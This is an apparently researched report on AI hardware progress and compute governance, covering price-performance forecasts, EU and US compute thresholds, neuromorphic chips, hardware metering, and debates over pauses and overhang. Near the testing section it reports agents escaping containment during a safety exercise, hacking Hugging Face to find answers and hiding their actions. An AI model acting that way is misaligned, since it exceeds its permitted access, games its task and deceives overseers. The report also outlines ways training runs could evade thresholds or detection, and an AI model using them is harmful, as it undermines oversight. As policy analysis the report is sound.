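An error of a factor of 10,000 in the estimated ceiling would change the ten-year forecast by less than a third, but the 30-year forecast about fivefold.

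The default ceiling is a rough guess. Epoch AI multiplied Ho and colleagues' 4-bit limit of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J by the energy a dollar would buy at one cent per kilowatt-hour, then spread the result over ten years. But the model's starting figure, for the H100, assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Using 16 bits for both figures lowers the ceiling tenfold, to about 10^22, which is still within the model's range of 10^21 to 10^25. Other bottlenecks could stop progress before energy does.

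### AI that designs chips

AI could change the growth rate if it helps engineers design better chips, which then run better AI. In Kurzweil's model, which includes this feedback, computing power grows with knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and spending. If spending also rises exponentially, growth keeps accelerating. The model has no diminishing returns, which helps explain why it predicted much faster growth than occurred.

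In *GATE*'s default settings, ten times as much research spending makes hardware efficiency grow only 1.4 times as fast, or 38 percent a year instead of 27.5. Each tenfold improvement in the hardware also slows further progress by about 16 percent. These settings rest on thin evidence. The estimated effect of research effort comes from data on the chess program Stockfish, and Epoch AI reduced that estimate because more money does not buy proportionally more researchers. If AI supplied the research labor directly, the reduction might not apply. Without it, ten times the labor would make hardware efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast, or about 69 percent a year.

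AI already saves time on parts of chip design. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, with circuits that match or beat the human designs on size, power and delay. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks. Investors have put $335 million into Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that aims to automate the full process. So far, though, the NVCell result covers only one task, and Dean's forecast and the investment are expectations about the rest.

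Even if design were faster, manufacturing an advanced chip would still take more than 20 weeks, or about five months. If design takes 18 months, a new chip takes 23 months in total. Cutting design to one month would reduce the total to six, so a company could produce nearly four times as many generations in the same time. Each generation would probably improve less, because new transistor processes arrive years apart and most new designs would have to use the same process as the previous design.

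Producing chips in large numbers takes even longer. Kampman reports in *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* that NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026 but expected volume production only in the second half of the year. *GATE* cites figures of 1.6 to 2.2 years for building a new chip factory. Faster design would therefore improve performance per chip sooner than it would increase the number of chips.

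### Averages and unlikely breakthroughs

A forecaster can combine these possibilities by giving each a probability. In an illustrative ten-year forecast, the middle outcome is that price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, close to the recent trend.

| Improvement in ten years | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20% | 0.6 |
| 29-fold | 70% | 20.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 10% | 100 |

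The median improvement is 29. The average is about 121, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the unlikely breakthrough. If the chance of a breakthrough is lowered from 10 percent to 1 percent and the difference is added to the middle outcome, the average falls to about 34 but the median stays at 29. We can't tell from the record of past forecasts which of those two chances is right, so the average mostly reflects a guess.

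The median forecast, a 29-fold increase, does not reflect the 10 percent chance of a breakthrough that brings a 1,000-fold increase. Someone deciding how many power lines to build might reasonably plan around the median, but someone worried about a sudden jump in AI capabilities needs to know about the chance of a breakthrough.

The extreme outcome is also harder to reach than it seems. Constantin thought that replacing transistors with other kinds of switches might raise speeds by 5 to 1,000 times, or might never work. Even if a new technology cut the purchase price of an H100's worth of computing 1,000-fold, from $30,000 to $30, five years of electricity would still cost about $3,000 if energy efficiency didn't improve. The total cost would therefore fall only about 11-fold.

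## Laws that use computing capacity to identify risky AI

Some governments have laws that use a model's training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and a chip's speed to decide who may buy it. Both kinds of rule set a threshold in advance, so they can go wrong if hardware develops in ways lawmakers did not expect.

### Why regulators count compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model at little cost, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute easier to govern:

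- Detectability: training a large model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power.
- Excludability: governments and companies can keep people from getting chips.
- Quantifiability: people can measure, report and verify an amount of computation.
- A concentrated supply chain: a few companies dominate key steps such as chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips.

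These properties matter because compute is related to what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that models' errors fall fairly smoothly and predictably as training compute grows. Particular abilities are less predictable. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A compute threshold can therefore identify models that may have new abilities, but it can't show which abilities they have.

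### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The law classifies such a model as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and misuse.

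According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, but may contest the presumption that the model belongs in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

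The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. In an annex, the European Commission (2025) gives two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

The first method multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak FLOP/s and the share of that peak the run achieves. For example, training a model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at 50 percent of their 16-bit peak takes about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The second method, which works for many large language models, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by about six.

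Providers must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data they throw away. They do not have to count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a larger model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one. Estimates may be off by 30 percent, so a provider could report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure is above the threshold. Operations count equally at any precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach the threshold in about half the time on the same chips.

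The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, and it can do so without reopening the whole law. Article 51 mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as one reason for a change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 in July.

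At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 FLOP in less than five hours.

### State laws and export controls in the United States

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in US President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The order also covered large computing clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes as those exceeding 10^20 operations per second with fast network links. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 H100 chips at peak 16-bit performance, or 50,000 at 8-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

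States have since adopted this threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The National Law Review reports that the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can make them itself.

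New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed in March 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions. An earlier version used compute to decide which developers counted as large. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test.

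Federal export controls apply to chips rather than models. In October 2022 and October 2023, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules define the restricted chips by performance, in categories 3A090 and 4A090. The 2023 version scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so lower precision does not inflate the score. Separate restrictions cover equipment for making advanced chips, including EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have mostly succeeded, although some buyers get around them through third countries.

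### What a training run's power use reveals

An inspector who knows how much electricity a data center uses can estimate the most computation it could have done, though the estimate depends on how efficient the chips are. The table shows the energy needed for 10^25 FLOP and the average power needed to do it in 90 days.

| Efficiency (FLOP/J) | Comparable to | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
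| 10^12 | H100 at 16 bits | 2.8 gigawatt-hours | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10^15 | CMOS limit at 8 bits, central estimate | 2.8 megawatt-hours | 1.3 kilowatts |
| 3 × 10^19 | Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 0.09 kilowatt-hours | 0.04 watts |

At 10^15 FLOP/J, the training run would draw about as much power as an electric heater, and no utility would notice it. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, the whole run would take about as much energy as bringing a liter of water to a boil, so nobody could tell from power use that someone had trained a model.

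At recent rates of improvement, conventional chips will take 21 to 27 years to go from 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/J. Meanwhile, the largest training runs are becoming easier to detect, because their compute has grown much faster than efficiency and their energy use has therefore risen about 3.6-fold a year. A run of exactly 10^25 FLOP is already inconspicuous, since it draws 1.3 megawatts, about one seven-hundredth of what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw.

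Hardware that uses little power can still take up a lot of space. A developer using slow reversible chips, for example, would need more of them to finish in the same time. Even if the developer's electricity use didn't stand out, an inspector might notice the building or the shipments of chips.

Power use is an imperfect signal even today. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study has measured its false alarm rate. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody in that test was trying to hide the training. One possible signal is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply and add, but this might not work on a spiking chip that only adds.

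Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though it's unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest runs. More efficient chips would make each site harder to find.

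### Counting operations on unconventional chips

In-memory chips are the easiest of the new types to fit into these laws. NorthPole does ordinary digital arithmetic, so its operations can be counted like a GPU's. Even for an analog chip, the maker can report how many multiplications the chip's grid of memory devices replaces.

Whether these laws cover a model can depend on how they define an operation. NorthPole's language model test used 4-bit integers. California's law explicitly covers integer operations, while Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Read literally, the EU threshold might not apply to a model trained entirely with integers, although that would defeat its purpose.

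Spiking chips cause a deeper problem because they skip many of the operations a GPU would perform. The Commission's hardware formula requires one peak rate, but Hala Point has both a headline rate in operations per second and a rate in synapses per second that is about 50 times lower. If a spiking network skips 99 percent of its operations, a training run that would take 10^25 operations on GPUs might count as only 10^23, even if the model is equally capable.

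The same question arises for some conventional models, because they use only part of their network for each token. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, notes that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and that the field needs standard methods.

For now, spiking machines are too slow for the ambiguity to matter. Hala Point would take 16 years to perform 10^25 operations at its higher rate and more than 800 years at its lower one.

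The laws suit quantum computers least, because a quantum gate isn't an arithmetic operation. Even if each gate counted as one, a machine with 1,000 logical qubits, each performing 20,000 operations per second, would need about 16 billion years to reach 10^25 operations. No existing quantum computer can train a powerful model, and one that could would have to do it in far fewer steps, so the count would not indicate the model's abilities.

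### The argument that neuromorphic chips escape the rules

Kashif and colleagues argue that three of the tools regulators use don't work on neuromorphic chips. A FLOP count misses computing that happens only when a spike arrives. Auditors can't inspect a fixed set of weights if the chip keeps changing them while in use. And developers can't fully document the training data if the chip learns from whatever its sensors pick up.

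The main evidence for the first claim is IBM's test of NorthPole, which is a poor example because the chip has no spiking neurons and, in the test, ran a finished model with fixed weights. Compute thresholds count the computation used in training. By the Commission's formula, training a model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/550 of the EU threshold. The model would fall below the threshold whichever chip later ran it.

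Kashif and colleagues also suggest, as a rough inference rather than a measurement, that NorthPole needs about 100 times fewer operations than an H100 for similar accuracy. Both chips ran the same model, which takes about the same number of operations on either chip unless one skips some.

The argument about changing weights is stronger. Some spiking chips, including Intel's Loihi, can learn while in use. The AI Act's cumulative count covers methods that improve a model "prior to deployment", so the compute a chip uses to learn afterward might not count. Someone who modifies an existing model generally becomes a provider with duties of their own only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A chip could change its behavior a great deal without using that much compute.

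This matters most for devices such as medical monitors and vehicles, where low power is valuable and a failure could hurt someone. Such devices are too small to reach the 10^25 threshold, but other parts of the AI Act may cover them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start to apply in August 2028. Kashif and colleagues point out that the Act calls for developers to document how high-risk systems work, which is difficult if a system keeps changing.

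Kashif and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report the share of a chip's synapses that have changed over a given period. If 50,000 of 100 million synapses change, the ratio is 0.05 percent. An auditor could take a sudden rise as a warning that the chip is learning something new or that someone has tampered with it. But the ratio doesn't measure how much each change matters, and they say that microscopic differences in weights can alter the behavior of a whole network. They also propose publishing the energy used per answer, which would help buyers compare chips but give little information about how dangerous a model is.

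### Whether governments could control the new hardware

Governments could keep people from buying neuromorphic, in-memory or quantum machines, just as they can with GPUs, but existing controls target particular chips and factories. Kashif and colleagues warn that export rules based on computing speed might miss neuromorphic chips entirely, because these chips can be useful at low speeds.

The new chips may not need the most advanced factories either. Ansari notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production below 7 nanometers in 2023, but IBM made NorthPole with an older 12-nanometer process. Chinese universities have built their own brain-inspired and in-memory machines, including Darwin Monkey, so an American ban on exporting finished chips would not deprive China of that technology.

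Few companies make neuromorphic computers today. Kashif and colleagues describe the supply chain as "juvenile", with small production runs and high engineering costs. A government could probably identify every large buyer. If the chips became good enough to train leading AI models, manufacturers would have to produce them in much larger numbers, which would take more factories and equipment. Inspectors could find these even if the supply chain turned out to be less concentrated than the one for GPUs.

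Quantum computers are even easier to control because they are rare, expensive and often available only through a cloud service. The provider could refuse a customer or record what the customer runs, and no one would have to convert quantum gates into FLOP.

### Thresholds as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that they measure danger precisely. Developers can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, and regulators can choose which models to examine more closely without testing every one.

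A threshold also exempts most small developers. Performing 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, and renting the chips would cost $14 million to $28 million. If price-performance keeps improving at recent rates, that cost will fall tenfold in about six to eight years, and many more developers could then exceed the threshold.

Better algorithms let more capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Over five years, that is a factor of about 100, so a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train could take only 10^23. Cheaper hardware also brings more ordinary models above the threshold, but raising the threshold to exclude them would exclude more of the capable models too.

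The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 is therefore as important as its power to change the number. Designating such models could also help with a loophole in the counting rules. A developer could train a large model, keep it private and use it to teach a smaller one. The computation used to train the large model would not count toward the smaller model's total, though the computation used to generate private training data for the smaller model would. The National Law Review reported that New York's law, before its final amendment, explicitly covered models made this way.

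These defenses work only if somebody uses the powers. The EU can update its threshold, but in July 2026 it still had the one from 2023, despite years of hardware growth. New types of chips could require a much faster response.

### Verifying compute in hardware

All these laws rely on developers to report their own numbers. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to check such reports or enforce limits through hardware, and rated how close each is to practical use. The methods that track physical objects would mostly work for any type of chip. Inspectors can already visit data centers, and analysts can use customs records to track semiconductor shipments. Governments could also set up a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction.

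A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The chip needs a secret key that its owner can't copy, but it doesn't have to perform floating-point operations.

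Methods that count operations are less mature and more closely tied to present designs. H100s already have counters that record FLOP, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner might be able to alter the results through the chip's firmware. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. Each circuit would allow a set amount of use and then block part of the chip until it received a new license. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

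Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and widespread use another 4 years. If work started now, meters would become common between 2032 and 2034. A spiking or analog chip would need a different meter, and regulators would first have to decide what it should count.

Secure areas inside chips could let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. But the versions Ansari reviewed did not yet support work spread over many GPUs, and a 10^25 FLOP run lasting 90 days would need about 3,200 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak. Owners could also attack the hardware. Ansari thinks it would be enough if cheating cost companies more than complying, and if tampering by a government left evidence, as inspectors try to ensure with nuclear material.

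The 2026 work therefore supports the claim that new hardware would still leave traces in factories and shipments, but not the claim that regulators could easily tell how much computing it had done. Even the first claim depends on who owns the factories. Ansari warns that production may spread to more countries before the more ambitious checks are ready, especially as China invests in its own chip industry. Governments that now influence a few manufacturers could then no longer ensure that every advanced chip includes a meter.

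## Policy choices when the limits of hardware are unknown

Hardware meters are unlikely to be common before the 2030s, but governments and AI developers have to make decisions sooner. They don't know whether compute will level off, keep growing for decades or jump because of a new kind of chip. Which of these happens affects how quickly dangerous capabilities spread and whether it would be safe to pause AI development for a few years. It also matters to developers such as Google DeepMind, whose safety plan assumes that AI will improve gradually.

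### How cheaper compute spreads capabilities

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model for the same money. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to training data rather than compute.

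In the model, hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the price-performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms, both of which improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion today. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months and hardware price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, the cost falls about 3.5-fold a year, or 100-fold every 3.7 years.

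| | Cost of Capability X | Who can afford it | What $1 billion buys, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | The largest developers | 1 |
| After 3.7 years | $10 million | Smaller companies too | 100 times as much |
| After 7.3 years | $100,000 | Small research groups and some individuals too | 10,000 times as much |

The largest developers stay ahead, so they will usually be the first to discover a dangerous ability. That leaves 3.7 years to prepare before smaller companies can reproduce it. If hardware stopped improving today, that period would lengthen only to five years, because better algorithms account for most of the fall in cost. If price-performance instead jumped tenfold soon after the discovery, the period would shrink to 1.8 years.

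The real period could be longer, since leading developers continue to raise their spending and often keep their best algorithms secret. It could also be zero if a developer or a thief publishes a model's parameters, which would give everyone the ability at once.

Leaders can use their better models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. But Pilz and colleagues point out that this advantage fades when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has little left to gain, and others can catch up.

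### Whether a pause would store up a jump

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. Once someone writes the software, many of these systems could appear almost immediately. A pause in AI development might create a similar situation. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on improving AI, during which chips keep getting better. When the ban ends, developers can train models with far more compute than before, and capabilities might jump to where they would have been without the ban. Safety researchers would have had less time to study each level of capability than under steady progress.

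One commenter on the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated that the first training runs after a three-year pause would effectively be about 32,000 times larger than those before it. The commenter assumed that three generations of chips would each be four times better, for a factor of 64, and that algorithms would improve by another factor of 64. Developers would also double their spending every year, for a factor of eight.

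That figure is far too high by the trends measured since. At 1.49-fold a year, price-performance improves only 3.3-fold in three years, while algorithms that halve the computation needed every nine months become 16 times as efficient. With the same increase in spending, the jump is about 420-fold. Without a pause, fivefold annual growth in training compute and the same progress in algorithms would have produced a 2,000-fold increase. The pause would therefore still have slowed progress overall, but the remaining progress would have come all at once.

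The post argues that a pause would slow every input to AI, not just training, because chip companies would invest less in research and factories and fewer people would enter the field. Commenters replied that chips have other buyers, and that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs while companies kept deploying existing models. Later figures partly support the commenters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. Some of that compute was for serving customers, which could continue during a pause. If a pause immediately halved chip sales but they then grew 2.5-fold a year, they would still be almost eight times today's level after three years. A pause might also deter investors and reduce that growth rate,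 which would leave a smaller overhang.

There are few historical examples of overhang. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and a burst of growth followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely advanced between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before another pause. LessWrong commenters suggested the US navy between the world wars as another example, though a navy's size depends mainly on international politics.

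AI Impacts concludes that overhang is possible but should not be the default expectation. Temporary bans often become permanent or give way to new restrictions, and talent and money go elsewhere in the meantime. However, its search found hardly any cases in which development of a technology stopped while its main input kept improving, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence about what would happen if AI development stopped under the same conditions.

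Some people cite hardware overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly, while hardware is still scarce enough to keep progress gradual. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. An AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might be smart enough to invent better algorithms, so scarce hardware would not guarantee gradual progress.

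Developers have little idle hardware at present. In March 2026, several told Albergotti (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026) that they feared they had spent too little on compute. The title of Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) also describes a shift from spare compute to a shortage. But if someone found a much better training method tomorrow, developers could move chips from serving customers to training.

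In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) proposes a way for developers to benefit from hardware growth during a pause. A developer would first spend months using all its compute for safety research. It would then develop at the pace it would have kept without a pause, instead of rushing to catch up. In Gan's scenario compute quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for work that would have taken half without the delay. It can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers.

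In simulations of one such policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. These estimates are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. The benefit also depends on how much compute grows during the year of delay. The developer would need a fifth of its compute to follow the old schedule if compute grew 2.5-fold, but half if compute had stopped growing. The developer would also have to avoid using its new hardware to go faster.

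### Safety plans that assume gradual progress

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump if inputs such as compute, data and research effort increase gradually. It makes no assumption about the rate of progress per year, which could become very fast if AI speeds up research.

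If AI capabilities are assumed to improve gradually, developers can test their safety methods on each model and prepare for the next few, without having to protect against arbitrarily powerful systems. This approach can still work when there are surprises if they are rare, confined to narrow abilities, and not so large that a model goes from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step.

Decent evidence supports continuity in this sense. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted average scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. The few cases they found of a model going from chance to over 90 percent accuracy on a task also involved about ten times more compute, and smaller increases in compute might have revealed the change earlier.

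A sudden hardware gain would be consistent with the assumption, but inputs would no longer grow gradually. If compute became 1,000 times cheaper, a developer could train its next model with 1,000 times the compute for the same money. The model's abilities could follow the existing trend and still surprise everyone, because a forecast that works for a tenfold increase in compute may fail for a 1,000-fold increase.

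The developer could avoid this by first training models with 10 and 100 times the old compute and testing each one. Together, the two extra runs would use only 11 percent as much compute as the final one. But testing takes time, and a competitor might skip it. After a large hardware gain, gradual progress would depend more on developers' restraint than on the technology.

New hardware could also make a different type of model practical, for which no trend exists yet. Shah and colleagues think a new training method is unlikely to bring a sudden improvement. They say they would have to rethink their approach if another paradigm replaced deep learning, but argue that this is also unlikely, partly because companies have invested so much in deep learning.

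Existing models might also become more capable, since many give better answers when they use more computation per answer. Shah and colleagues warn that outsiders could find a cheap way to improve a deployed model's performance, giving users abilities that nobody has tested for safety. Much cheaper hardware could have a similar effect.

### What each response has to assume

No response to these problems requires an exact forecast of where hardware growth will end, but each depends on other knowledge.

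| Response | What people need to know in advance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Which abilities are dangerous and how to detect them | Delayed releases |
| Thresholds revised on a schedule | Roughly what a given amount of compute can do until the next review | Repeated political negotiation |
| Tracking each type of hardware | Which designs could become important | Gathering data that companies keep private |
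| Limits on chips or research | How much compute is safe | Lost benefits and intrusive monitoring |
| Resilience | Which kinds of harm to prepare for | Spending that may turn out to be unnecessary |

### Testing models before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

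The order covers models based on what they can do. A model trained on spiking chips or with a far better algorithm would face the same tests as any other, and nobody would have to count its operations. But the tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered. Taking part is also voluntary. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, though Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the order could become a foundation for stricter federal oversight.

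Some critics think even voluntary review is too burdensome. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn that companies relying on other firms' models may have to wait longer for new capabilities. The White House seemed wary of going further. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, it denied overseeing AI models and described such oversight as overreach that would chill free speech and innovation.

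Others object that testing comes too late, because the dangerous model already exists by then. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. A review just before release can't prevent harm that a model causes earlier.

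Tests can also miss abilities that users later discover. Tracking hardware is still necessary even with tests, because protections take time to build. Google DeepMind plans to prepare protections according to forecasts of when models will reach a dangerous level of ability, and those forecasts depend partly on compute.

### Revising thresholds and watching for new hardware

As algorithms improve, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 in one year and 6.3 in two, so a fixed compute threshold such as the EU's goes out of date. Regular revisions can correct for this steady improvement, but they handle sudden changes less well. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

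Regulators could also start a review whenever a new type of chip reached, say, 5 percent of total capacity. In the invented example of a design that starts at 1 percent and grows tenfold a year, this would happen early in the second year, well before the change was obvious in the total. But early warning helps only if someone can act on it, and chip companies would probably have to report their sales by type. This trigger would also miss better ways of using existing chips, because they would add no new hardware to the figures.

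### Limiting chips and research

The strictest proposals try to prevent dangerous training altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

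Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. Hidden training on 16 H100s would be possible but slow. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the chips would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24.

Better algorithms would soon undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little to need approval. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The second category could plausibly include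 some hardware research, such as work on powerful chips that inspectors can't monitor.

Faster chips would also make the limits harder to enforce. If performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a single chip will match 16 H100s around 2028. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips rather than look for clusters.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. Governments could also misuse the monitoring to control their citizens. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. They also concede that the treaty might fail if AI came to need much less compute, which nobody can rule out.

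Sastry and colleagues discuss a less intrusive option, which is to limit how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year. This would reduce overhang directly, because the extra chips would not exist when a pause ended. It would also leave fewer chips for medicine, science and other ordinary uses.

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards, and *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that it would also ban exports of AI chips to some countries. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says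 the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements.

The pause in the second bill could create the overhang that critics of pauses fear, unless it came with limits on hardware. It might also gain little time, since Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

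The ban in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* does not depend on compute. The act defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. New chips can't make that definition obsolete, but a court would have to decide what counts as "a broad range". A loose reading of the first part could cover systems already in use.

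### Making society more resilient

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, as the access effect implies. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, is the most neglected defense and should become central. They also expect people and organizations to change more slowly than AI, which would limit the speed of AI's effects even if hardware improved very quickly.

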